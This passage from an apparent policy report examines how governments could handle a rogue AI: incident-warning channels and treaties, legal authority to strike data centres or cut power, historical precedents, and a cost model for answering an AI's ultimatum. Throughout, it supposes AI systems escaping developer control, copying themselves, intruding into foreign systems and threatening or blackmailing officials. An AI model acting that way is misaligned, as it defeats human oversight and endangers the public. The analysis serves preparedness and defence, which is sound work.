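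A government can suspend a hotline, as China did with its line to the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of what they had agreed.

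At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry called the link an AI channel. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said each side would use it to tell the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He said the channel was still being built.

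The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this was not in any written statement from the talks. Officials in a crisis would therefore have no text to cite.

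Much about the planned US-China AI incident channel is undecided. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

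OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian portal would probably have met Triolo's test but not Chan's. The lower threshold would give earlier warnings and keep the people who send and receive them in practice, but it might also produce so many notices that an important one went unread. The two governments could reduce that risk by having technical staff exchange a weekly list of minor cases and telephoning only about cases that are still spreading or threaten essential services. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

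Triolo also pointed out that both countries would first need to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. The US government cannot warn China about an escape that an American company has kept secret. Because the channel is between the US and China, Britain would hear of a Chinese warning only if someone passed it on.

### The nuclear accident convention as a model

A treaty already obliges governments to warn one another about accidents involving one dangerous technology, nuclear energy. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Britain, the United States, China and Russia are parties to it.

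The duty applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must say what happened, when and where, and then supply further information, including the likely cause, the expected course of the release and the protective measures it has taken. Each party must also name a contact point that is always available.

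A similar treaty for AI could require a state to warn others when a developer could no longer stop every copy of a model, or when an agent had entered critical systems abroad. In its first notice, the state could identify the model, report whether its weights had left the developer's control, and list signs that other countries should look for on their networks. Like the nuclear convention, the treaty should cover probable releases as well as confirmed ones, since officials may need weeks to prove that a copy has escaped.

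Some parts of the nuclear model would be hard to transfer to AI. Forecasters can predict where the wind will carry fallout, but an AI could reach any connected country, so the first warning would have to go to everyone. Governments know where their reactors are but may not know which models their companies are testing. A country might also be able to conceal an AI incident completely. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident without help from Moscow, whereas most victims of the 2026 intrusions learned of them only from the developer.

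The nuclear convention also has limits that an AI treaty would probably share. It imposes no penalties and lets states decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments would almost certainly want a similar exemption for military and intelligence AI, which might include some of the most dangerous systems.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House argues that governments rarely invent new arrangements in a crisis and more often adopt ones already prepared. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which committed countries to phasing down a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. American officials had led the drafting of a text years earlier, so negotiators could agree on it comparatively fast when the politics changed. The nuclear convention also fits the argument, since governments adopted it only five months after Chernobyl and the drafters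 could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985.

According to Chatham House, a draft AI treaty should settle the main obligations and technical terms in advance, and outline how countries would enforce the obligations. It should consist of separate parts, so that governments can adopt whichever ones suit the crisis, and rely on existing institutions for enforcement where possible. Countries could agree on the wording without signing anything, and leave disputes about cost and sovereignty for later. International bodies could also write their own emergency procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

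Chatham House focuses mainly on the rules governments make after a crisis, and Kigali was slow compared with an emergency that might last three days. A draft could also go out of date as AI changes. But some of the most useful documents would be short and routine, such as a standard warning form or a list of what a host government will do in the first hour after a request. Officials could agree on these now and revise them every year.

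A broader treaty looks unlikely for now. Chan thinks an AI arms control agreement is a very remote prospect. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A promise to send warnings would be easier for him to accept, since it would not restrict what American companies build.

### Why a state might hide an incident

Even a government that had promised to give warning would have reasons to keep quiet. Announcing that a model has escaped reveals how capable it is, and perhaps how it got out, which is valuable information to a rival in a close technological race. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust between Washington and Beijing, including accusations of AI theft. American officials might wonder whether a Chinese request for technical details was meant to protect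 hospitals or to copy the model.

A government might also fear that other countries would not believe its explanation. If an American AI damaged the Chinese power grid, a message calling this an accident could sound like a cover story for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately. The American explanation would be even harder to believe if China traced the damage to an American company before hearing from Washington. The government might still think it safer to stay silent for a few hours, particularly if engineers thought they could fix the problem before anyone noticed.

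A government might also keep an incident quiet for reasons that have little to do with rivalry. Ministers may want to avoid embarrassment or protect the company, or the model might belong to a secret military programme. A government that learned of another country's incident by spying might stay silent to protect its source.

A warning system can give governments less reason to stay silent. The agreement could state that sending a notice is not an admission of fault, as the EU's code of practice already does for companies. The first message could list the signs of an intrusion without revealing how the model works. Triolo thought the US–China channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Exchanging notices about minor incidents would also give each government a record of the other's honesty before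 it had to rely on a more serious warning.

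## Who can order the use of lethal force

A British prime minister can order a military strike without a vote in Parliament, and US presidents have often done so without a vote in Congress. Either leader could have a data centre bombed within hours if a rogue AI were running there, although this would seldom be lawful. Leaders might also have to decide whether to use armed force at home against people protecting or obeying the AI, and whether to cut off electricity or networks that keep patients alive. No government is known to have made any of these decisions about a rogue AI. The closest precedent is the hijacking of an airliner, when leaders may have minutes to decide whether to kill some people to save others.

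### Three decisions that could kill people

| Decision | Governing law | Who decides in Britain | Main legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking a staffed data centre abroad | UN Charter, then the law of armed conflict | Prime minister, usually with the cabinet | Self-defence against an armed attack, with limits on harm to civilians |
| Using force at home against people who protect or obey the AI | Criminal law and the Human Rights Act | Police commanders, and ministers if the police need troops | Force must be reasonable, and lethal force absolutely necessary |
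| Cutting power or networks on which patients depend | Emergency and utility laws, and the Human Rights Act | The minister who holds the relevant power | The harm must be proportionate, and officials must try to protect patients |

The UN Charter governs whether a country may use force on another's territory, and the law of armed conflict governs how it does so. Armed forces may aim only at military objectives, meaning people who are fighting and things that contribute effectively to an enemy's military action. A data centre running an AI that belongs to no army does not clearly meet this definition, and the technicians inside would almost certainly be civilians.

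A strike could also hurt people far from the building. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work, but Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* notes that they mainly supported civilian services, including healthcare. The morning after the strikes, people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis or check their bank balances. Russia and Ukraine have also attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions such attacks raise.

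Within a country's borders, the police deal with people who help an AI. A guard who keeps engineers out because of a forged order may be committing no crime, and an employee who knowingly obstructs a shutdown may only deserve arrest. Officers may shoot if it is absolutely necessary to protect somebody from violence, for example if a person is about to set off an explosion on the AI's instructions. The same test applies whether or not the person is obeying an AI.

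A power cut is different because nobody is trying to harm the patients. Officials can also reduce the number of deaths by checking hospital generators and moving people who use ventilators at home. English law gives no clear answer if ministers know that some patients will almost certainly die despite these precautions. Courts have generally rejected necessity as a defence to murder. But in 2000 the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, even though the weaker twin would die, because otherwise both would. Ministers who cut the power under valid emergency regulations would probably have a stronger legal defence than a private citizen, but they could not set aside the right to life. They would have to show that they had looked for a less harmful option and protected patients as well as time allowed.

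### The British chain of authority

The power to send British forces into action is part of the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without needing an Act of Parliament. The constitutional lawyer Gavin Phillipson told a House of Commons committee that, by long-established convention, the prime minister or the cabinet exercises this power. The order then goes through the Defence Secretary. The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026) explains that the Defence Council, a formal body dating from 1964, gives the Defence Secretary the legal authority to command the armed forces.

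The Chief of the Defence Staff, the most senior officer, turns the decision into military orders. According to Forces News' *Why Air Chief Marshal Sir Rich Knighton is the most powerful head*, Knighton is the first holder of the post to command the heads of the navy, army and air force. Ministers can therefore give an order to a single officer.

By convention, the Commons should have a chance to debate military action before troops are committed. A government statement in Parallel Parliament (2016) quotes the Cabinet Manual, the official guide to how government works, on this convention. In August 2013 MPs voted against attacking Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result. But the convention has an exception for emergencies, and governments have also acted without a prior vote on other grounds. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*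 gives the examples of Mali in 2013, where British forces had no combat role, and the 2018 strikes on Syrian chemical weapons facilities.

In March 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, let the United States use British bases to attack Iranian missile sites. The government decided on a Sunday evening and told MPs the next day (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A decision to strike a rogue AI would probably also be made before MPs were told. The Liberal Democrat MP Calum Miller has proposed a bill that would legally require parliamentary approval, but it allows exemptions in emergencies (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces (Deployment Outside the UK) Bill*).

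If the police need help from soldiers, they ask for military aid to the civil authorities. The request normally goes through the Home Office to a defence minister, who expects the police to show that they lack the skills or equipment and cannot get them elsewhere in time. Most of this help is unarmed, such as driving fuel to hospital generators. Soldiers support the police rather than replace them, and have no greater right to use force than any other citizen.

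The 1980 siege of the Iranian embassy in London shows how the police can briefly hand control to the army. After the gunmen killed a hostage, ministers approved an assault and a senior police officer signed a note giving control to the army's special forces. The soldiers stormed the building, killed five of the six gunmen, and returned control to the police. A similar handover could work at a data centre where armed people were holding engineers hostage, but it would be far harder to justify if the people inside had only locked the doors.

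### The American chain of authority

The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. Orders to use force normally run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander responsible for the region or type of operation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, advises the president but does not command the forces.

Congress tried to limit this power with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and report to it within 48 hours of doing so. The forces must leave after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to withdraw safely, unless Congress has approved the operation. A strike on a data centre would be over long before any of these time limits expired.

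The limits at home are stricter. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or Congress permits it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against a rebellion or where people are obstructing federal law by force. A few employees refusing to switch off a server would be a weak reason to invoke it. State governors can use their National Guard, which the 1878 Act does not cover while the governor is in command. A 1985 Supreme Court ruling allows police to use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to think the person poses a serious danger to others.

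### What the advisers may decide

As in any other emergency, scientists would advise ministers, who would make the decision. Scientists could estimate whether destroying a building would stop the AI, but ministers would have to judge whether that justified killing the technicians inside.

In Britain, the attorney general advises ministers on whether a strike would be lawful. Ministers would probably not go ahead if the advice were that it was unlawful, because commanders could face prosecution for carrying it out. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Chief of the Defence Staff, Michael Boyce, insisted on a clear assurance that the war would be legal. In an emergency lasting hours, the attorney general would need to be in the ministers' meeting from the start.

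Advisers can still affect who dies by the way they express doubt. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), believing the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. None of them had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated their right to life. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them, but it blamed the planning of the operation, in part because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A chief scientific adviser who thinks an AI is "likely" to be in a building should make sure that the pilot's commander is also told "likely".

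Targeting software complicates decisions about lethal force. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that American forces used AI, including Anthropic's Claude, to flag possible targets in Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that humans make the decisions. US law holds commanders responsible for lethal strikes but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in choosing targets. After an American strike hit an Iranian elementary school in February, some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. In a rogue AI emergency, commanders would also worry that the rogue AI might have tampered with the data behind a recommendation, so people should confirm the target using sources it could not have reached.

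### Would a strike be lawful self-defence?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a country's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". Suppose an AI in a foreign data centre is disabling computer systems in British hospitals, and patients are dying. To bomb the data centre lawfully without the host government's consent, Britain would have to show that it was under armed attack, that the right of self-defence applied against this attacker, that the host government would not or could not act, and that the strike was necessary and proportionate.

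An AI's actions could probably count as an armed attack if they caused deaths on a large scale. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify. Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said in 2018 that Britain would treat a cyber operation as an armed attack if it caused death and destruction on the scale of a conventional one. None of the known AI intrusions of 2026 came close to that scale. Britain also claims the right to act first against an imminent attack, though some governments dispute this. An untested threat from an AI would be weak evidence that an attack was imminent. No court has settled whether an armed attack requires intent. If an AI damaged hospitals while pursuing an unrelated task, lawyers might consider this closer to an industrial accident.

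It would also be hard to say whose attack it was. A country is responsible for the acts of its officials and of people who follow its instructions or are under its control. It is not normally responsible for those of a private company, so the escape of an American developer's model would not by itself make the United States the attacker. Since 2001 Britain and the United States have argued that they can also defend themselves against armed groups with no state behind them. The International Court of Justice has been more doubtful. Even the British and American view was designed for groups of people, so Britain would have to extend a disputed rule to cover software.

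A strike on an AI would still land on another country's territory. Britain and the United States argue that a victim may act there if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attack, but many countries have never accepted this. Britain would be expected to ask the host for help first if there was time. If the data centre were in the United States and the government could send federal agents there that afternoon, it would not meet the "unwilling or unable" test. Britain's case would be stronger against a government that refused even to pause one customer's machines, or one that had lost control of the area. If the host government consented to a strike, Britain would not need to rely on Article 51, but a government that consented could usually have the machines switched off instead.

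Finally, the strike has to be necessary and proportionate. Britain would need to show that blocking the AI's traffic, disconnecting the hospitals and pressing the data centre's owner would not work in time. It would also need good evidence that bombing the building would stop the attack. If copies of the AI were running elsewhere, the strike might kill technicians without saving any patients. Scientific advice matters most here, because a lawyer cannot judge whether a strike is necessary without knowing whether it would work.

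The dispute over British bases in March 2026 shows how governments and their critics apply these rules. Starmer argued that the only way to end the threat was to destroy Iran's missiles "at source", in their depots and launchers, according to the UK Government's *PM statement on Iran 1 March 2026* (2026). The government's published summary of its legal advice relied both on Britain's own self-defence, because Iranian attacks had threatened British personnel, and on the defence of allies who had asked for help, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran*. On 20 March the government extended the permission to use the bases to cover sites that Iran was using to attack ships, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

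The University of Birmingham's *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* accepts that Britain could shoot down missiles and drones aimed at its allies, but argues that attacking the missile facilities in Iran was "plainly beyond" self-defence. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out that British forces were only intercepting missiles while American forces attacked the sites. By the Birmingham argument, Britain could block a rogue AI's attacks but could not bomb the data centre they came from. That seems too strict if the blocking is failing and people are dying. However, the argument for stopping attacks "at source" is weaker for an AI than for a missile, because a missile launcher is in one place and has a known owner, which may not be true of an AI.

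If Britain did strike, it would have to report the action to the UN Security Council immediately. It would also have to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including an effective warning if circumstances allowed. Warning the staff to leave could save their lives, but the AI might read the warning and copy itself elsewhere.

### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Some strategists want governments to threaten AI projects before any emergency. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, or one that might escape control, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because each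 government would expect this, none would try. The three writers say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and are not calling for attacks.

The sabotage would start covertly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. The United States and Israel used similar cyberattacks to damage Iran's nuclear programme. But the threat of sabotage deters only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. An AI project may be much easier to hide than a uranium plant, and a government that overestimated a rival's progress might attack unnecessarily.

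*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race but warns that deterrence could fail. As companies improve their security, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. Companies would have good reason to improve their security anyway, since it also protects model weights from theft.

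The legal basis is doubtful too. Building a powerful AI is not an armed attack, and governments have no general legal right to destroy something because it may become dangerous later. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor.

For a government already facing a rogue AI, deterrence could make things worse. The threat of attack influences governments, but the AI may not care what happens to its developer's country. A government that expected rivals to bomb its data centres would have another reason to keep an AI's escape secret. A rival that found out might attack while engineers were still regaining control, and destroy the logs that would show where the AI's copies had gone. Deterrence may still help to prevent such an emergency, but governments that adopt it would need to agree not to attack a country for reporting an accident.

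### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, American leaders had to decide whether to shoot down hijacked passenger airliners. Hijackers had already crashed two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. A fourth, United 93, was heading for Washington when its passengers fought back, and it crashed in Pennsylvania. The 9/11 Commission later reconstructed what happened to the shootdown order.

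| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes |
| 10:10 | Controllers tell the fighter pilots over Washington that they may not shoot |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney, told that a hijacked aircraft is 80 miles away, authorises fighters to engage it |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls President George W. Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the regional air defence centre by instant message |
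| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots have the order |
| 10:42 | More fighters begin taking off from a base near Washington, under different orders |

Cheney decided "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing", according to his chief of staff. But the aircraft had crashed at least seven minutes earlier. The Secret Service was passing on reports from the civil aviation authority, which may have been following the flight's projected path rather than its radar signal. A map of where an AI is running could go out of date in the same way, and ministers might then order the bombing of a building the AI had already left.

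The order then took at least 16 minutes to get from Cheney to the regional air defence centre. Officers there did not pass it on to the pilots, because the commander was unsure of its implications and two others did not know how the pilots should carry it out. The pilots' only instructions were to identify an aircraft's type and tail number. Meanwhile, the fighter pilots from the other base had permission to shoot at their own discretion, after a general received instructions through the Secret Service. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about these fighters. The Commission found no evidence that air defence headquarters knew that morning that the fighters were flying under different rules.

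Cheney's authority to give the order was also in doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* noted that such orders normally go from the president to the secretary of defense, not through the vice president. Cheney and Bush said they had agreed on the policy in an earlier call. The Commission found no written record of that call, though its records were incomplete. Bush spoke to Rumsfeld shortly after 10:00, but they did not discuss shooting down aircraft.

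If the passengers had not acted, United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The military would have had 6 to 16 minutes to find it, get permission, pass on the order and intercept it. Air defence officials insisted that they would have succeeded, but the Commission was "not so sure".

A faster order would also have been dangerous. At about 10:30 the White House received a report of another hijacked aircraft 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to attack what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

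Giving commanders authority in advance would shorten the chain of command but would also remove the last chance to catch a mistake like that one. For a strike on a data centre, leaders could at least agree beforehand on the exact wording of the order and how the pilot's commander will check that the AI is still in the building.

### The German ruling on innocent passengers

Germany tried to settle the matter by law in 2005, when it passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that somebody intended to use to kill people. The Act followed an incident in January 2003, when an armed man took over a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt unless officials arranged a telephone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that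 he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once officials had met his demands.

Six frequent flyers challenged a German law that allowed the state to shoot down a passenger plane to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) overturned this power because it violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity. The court reasoned that killing them this way would treat them as objects in the state's rescue operation.

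The court rejected all the arguments it considered for shooting down the aircraft. It called the idea that passengers accept this risk when they board an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers would die soon anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and because nobody on the ground could be certain that they would die. It held that the state's duty to protect people on the ground did not justify killing people on the aircraft. The judges left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened to destroy the state.

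Uncertainty was important to the ruling. Pilots and cabin crew told the court that a fighter pilot can see little inside another aircraft, and that the situation on board can change within seconds. An order to shoot would therefore usually rest on suspicion. The judges had no such objection to shooting down an aircraft that was unmanned or carried only the attackers, partly because attackers can show they are harmless by turning away.

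The court also objected to letting one minister decide. The constitution required the whole German government to approve the use of troops in a disaster affecting more than one state, even in urgent cases. In 2012 the court relaxed another part of the ruling and allowed the armed forces to use military weapons at home in a catastrophe, but the ban on deliberately killing innocent passengers remained.

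The ruling binds only Germany, and it concerned action outside war. Its reasoning still helps to distinguish the decisions ministers might face with a rogue AI. An empty data centre is like the unmanned aircraft, so evacuating the staff first would remove the most serious objection to destroying it. Technicians trapped inside would be more like the passengers, although the government would be aiming at the machines and might have time to rescue the technicians.

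Patients in a power cut are less like the passengers, because officials can warn them, move them and supply generators. But if ministers knew that particular patients could not be moved and would die, the fact that nobody had targeted them would make little difference to those patients. The German judges' concern about uncertainty would then apply especially strongly, because the deaths would be almost certain while the benefit of the power cut might only be an estimate.

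## Answering an ultimatum from an AI

Ministers who received an ultimatum from an AI could comply, refuse, or try to stop the AI before it carried out its threat. Complying makes sense only if the concession would do less harm than it is likely to prevent. Even a severe threat may justify only a small concession, because ministers would have little reason to trust the AI's promise. The best evidence on how to choose comes from threats between states, hostage-taking, ransomware, and experiments in which AI models blackmailed fictional executives.

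### Demand, deadline and threat

The political scientist Alexander George studied coercive diplomacy, in which one government uses threats to make another stop or undo something. He described a full ultimatum as a specific demand, a time limit, and a threat of punishment that is believable and strong enough to make the other side comply. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, uses much the same definition in a book on ultimatums.

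George also described weaker forms. A government can convey urgency without naming a deadline. It can make a demand, take one limited step and wait. Or it can raise the pressure gradually, as an AI might by disabling one electricity substation every night. Officials would then have more time than under a single deadline, and clear proof of what the AI could do.

Compelling a change is harder than deterring one, because the target has to be seen giving way. Columbia SIPA's *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) summarises a chapter by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, which puts the historical success rate of demands for change at only 35%. The HCSS book, which draws on a new dataset, is more optimistic about ultimatums. Both count a demand as successful if the target gave in, so neither finding shows whether giving in was wise.

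The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that a threat must come with a promise not to carry it out if the target complies, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a state's promises are easier to believe if it has a reputation for restraint, and harder to believe if it is powerful. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this problem the "assurance dilemma" and traces it through efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from building nuclear weapons.

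A very capable AI would have the same problem. If it controlled a dozen power stations, ministers would believe its threat, but they would also wonder why it would give up the stations after getting what it wanted.

### Before the government replies

Officials would first have to authenticate the sender. Identifying who is behind an attack can take days, but it may be enough at first to check whether the sender controls the system it threatens. The criminals who attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 posted samples of stolen data as proof. An AI could likewise quote a file from the threatened system, or sign its messages with a digital key so that officials could recognise later messages from it.

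Impostors are a danger. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recalls advising churches whose staff had been kidnapped in Lebanon in the 1980s. Many convincing con men claimed to be in touch with the kidnappers, and two of them got a down payment from the Church of England.

Officials would then test whether the sender could do what it threatened. It helps to estimate ability and willingness separately. If engineers thought there was a 40% chance that the AI could cause the damage, and analysts thought there was a 50% chance that it would do so if it could, the overall chance of the damage would be 20%.

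Ministers also need to decide who may speak for the government. In 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. The US president, Richard Nixon, said in answer to a question that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the hostage-takers heard this on the news. Hours later they killed two Americans and a Belgian, according to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014). Nobody can be sure that the remark caused the killings, but it closed off further talks and became lasting American policy.

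An AI could write to the prime minister, a hospital manager and its own developer at the same time, and look for the one most willing to bargain. COBR would need to name one person to approve every reply, and ask everyone else to forward messages without replying. The person approving replies should probably not be the prime minister. Police negotiators usually have no authority to grant a demand, so they can gain time by truthfully saying that they need to consult someone.

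Officials can also gain time by asking exactly what would satisfy the demand, or by offering a small step in return for an extension. In the Frankfurt incident of 2003, the pilot landed after officials arranged the telephone call he wanted. But the AI can use an extension too, perhaps to copy itself, while officials wait for better evidence.

Meanwhile, the likely target needs protection. A water company can put staff on manual controls, hospitals can test their generators, and banks can store records offline. These steps are worth taking whatever ministers decide, though an AI watching the network might interpret visible preparations as a refusal.

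### When complying costs less than refusing

The choice between complying and refusing depends on four estimates:

- H, the harm the AI threatens
- q, the chance that it causes that harm if the government refuses
- k, the chance that it keeps its promise if the government complies
- D, the full cost of the concession

The expected loss from refusing is q × H. Complying costs D, and there is still a chance of 1 − k that the AI breaks its promise. Suppose that the danger is then the same as if the government had refused. The expected loss from complying is D + (1 − k) × q × H, which is smaller than the loss from refusing only if:

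D < k × q × H

Suppose an AI threatens £100 billion of damage, with q at 0.2 and k at 0.3. Refusing has an expected loss of £20 billion. Complying has an expected loss of £14 billion even if the concession is free, because the AI will probably break its promise. A concession is therefore worth at most the difference, £6 billion.

The chance that the AI keeps its promise is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If k were 0.1, the limit would fall to £2 billion. Protecting the target also lowers the limit. If engineers halved the chance of a successful attack, a concession would be worth at most £3 billion. Spending on manual controls can therefore be better value than paying for the demand.

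A concession that looks cheap can have a high D. Suppose the AI asks for something worth £2 billion, and each time the government pays there is a 75% chance of another demand of the same size. A government that kept paying would expect to spend £8 billion in total, which is over the limit.

Concessions that strengthen the AI can be worse. Handing over £100 million worth of computing power would add £10 billion to the expected cost if it raised the chance of a later £200 billion catastrophe by five percentage points. Ministers should be especially wary of demands for computing power, model weights, money or access to more systems. D should also include the effect of encouraging other people or AIs to try the same thing.

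The rule compares complying only with refusing and waiting, but acting against the AI may be better than either. Suppose a shutdown costs £3 billion and has an 80% chance of working. If it fails, the AI will certainly retaliate if it can, and there is a 40% chance that it can. The expected loss is £11 billion, less than the £14 billion that remains after a free concession. If the shutdown had only a 50% chance of working, the expected loss would be £23 billion, and refusing would be better. Ministers would therefore need to know how likely copies of the AI were to survive a shutdown.

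Multiplying probabilities by costs works badly for the most extreme threats. If somebody threatened £100 trillion of damage and ministers gave this only a one in a thousand chance, the rule would justify paying £30 billion, with k still at 0.3. Anyone could then extort money by exaggerating. A sensible government would want proof that the sender could carry out such a threat before giving it any weight, and would remember that paying would attract imitators. However, ministers might reasonably accept a higher expected cost to avoid a disaster from which the country could never recover.

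### Whether refusing hostage-takers deters them

The United States and Britain have long refused to make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. The main argument is that kidnappers who expect nothing should stop kidnapping. In the 1970s, Jenkins and other RAND researchers tested this at the US State Department's request and found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and later kidnappings. Kidnappers may not know the policy or believe it, and they can gain publicity even if nobody pays.

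New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reached a similar conclusion from a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Some economists disagree and estimate that far more Americans would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid.

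The evidence that refusing to pay ransoms endangers the people already held is stronger. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Some of the gap may reflect hostility to the United States and Britain rather than their ransom policies. But the gap also appears within a single group. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria and none of the four Americans.

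Governments have other reasons to refuse besides deterrence. Ransoms can pay for further attacks, and some political concessions would let hostage-takers decide a country's foreign policy. The second objection would be even more serious if an AI demanded a change in the law. Jenkins concluded that the kidnappers' fate matters most, because kidnappings decline where the police catch the culprits and break up their groups.

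Insight Monitor, a newsletter on terrorist financing, reviewed 20 countries and found large differences between what their governments said publicly about ransoms and what they did in private. In the 1980s the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to help free hostages in Lebanon. An AI trained on public records would have learned about cases like this as well as Britain's policy, and might not believe a minister who said that Britain never gives in.

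### Ireland's refusal in 2021

Early on 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, and demanded a ransom. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) puts the demand at almost $20 million. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack. It and the government announced the same day that they would not pay.

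Patients suffered immediately, as radiotherapy stopped at five centres and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The HSE lost its email and networked telephones, and staff went back to pen and paper. According to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the response teams had no prioritised list of clinical systems, so they could not restore the most important ones first.

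On 20 May the attackers posted a link to the decryption key without being paid. The HSE's contractors confirmed the next day that it worked, but the HSE had decrypted only about 47% of its servers by mid-June and did not finish until 21 September. Refusing to pay also did not keep the stolen data private. CCDCOE's *Ireland’s Health Service Executive ransomware attack (2021)* cites a report from two weeks after the attack that data on 520 patients was on the dark web.

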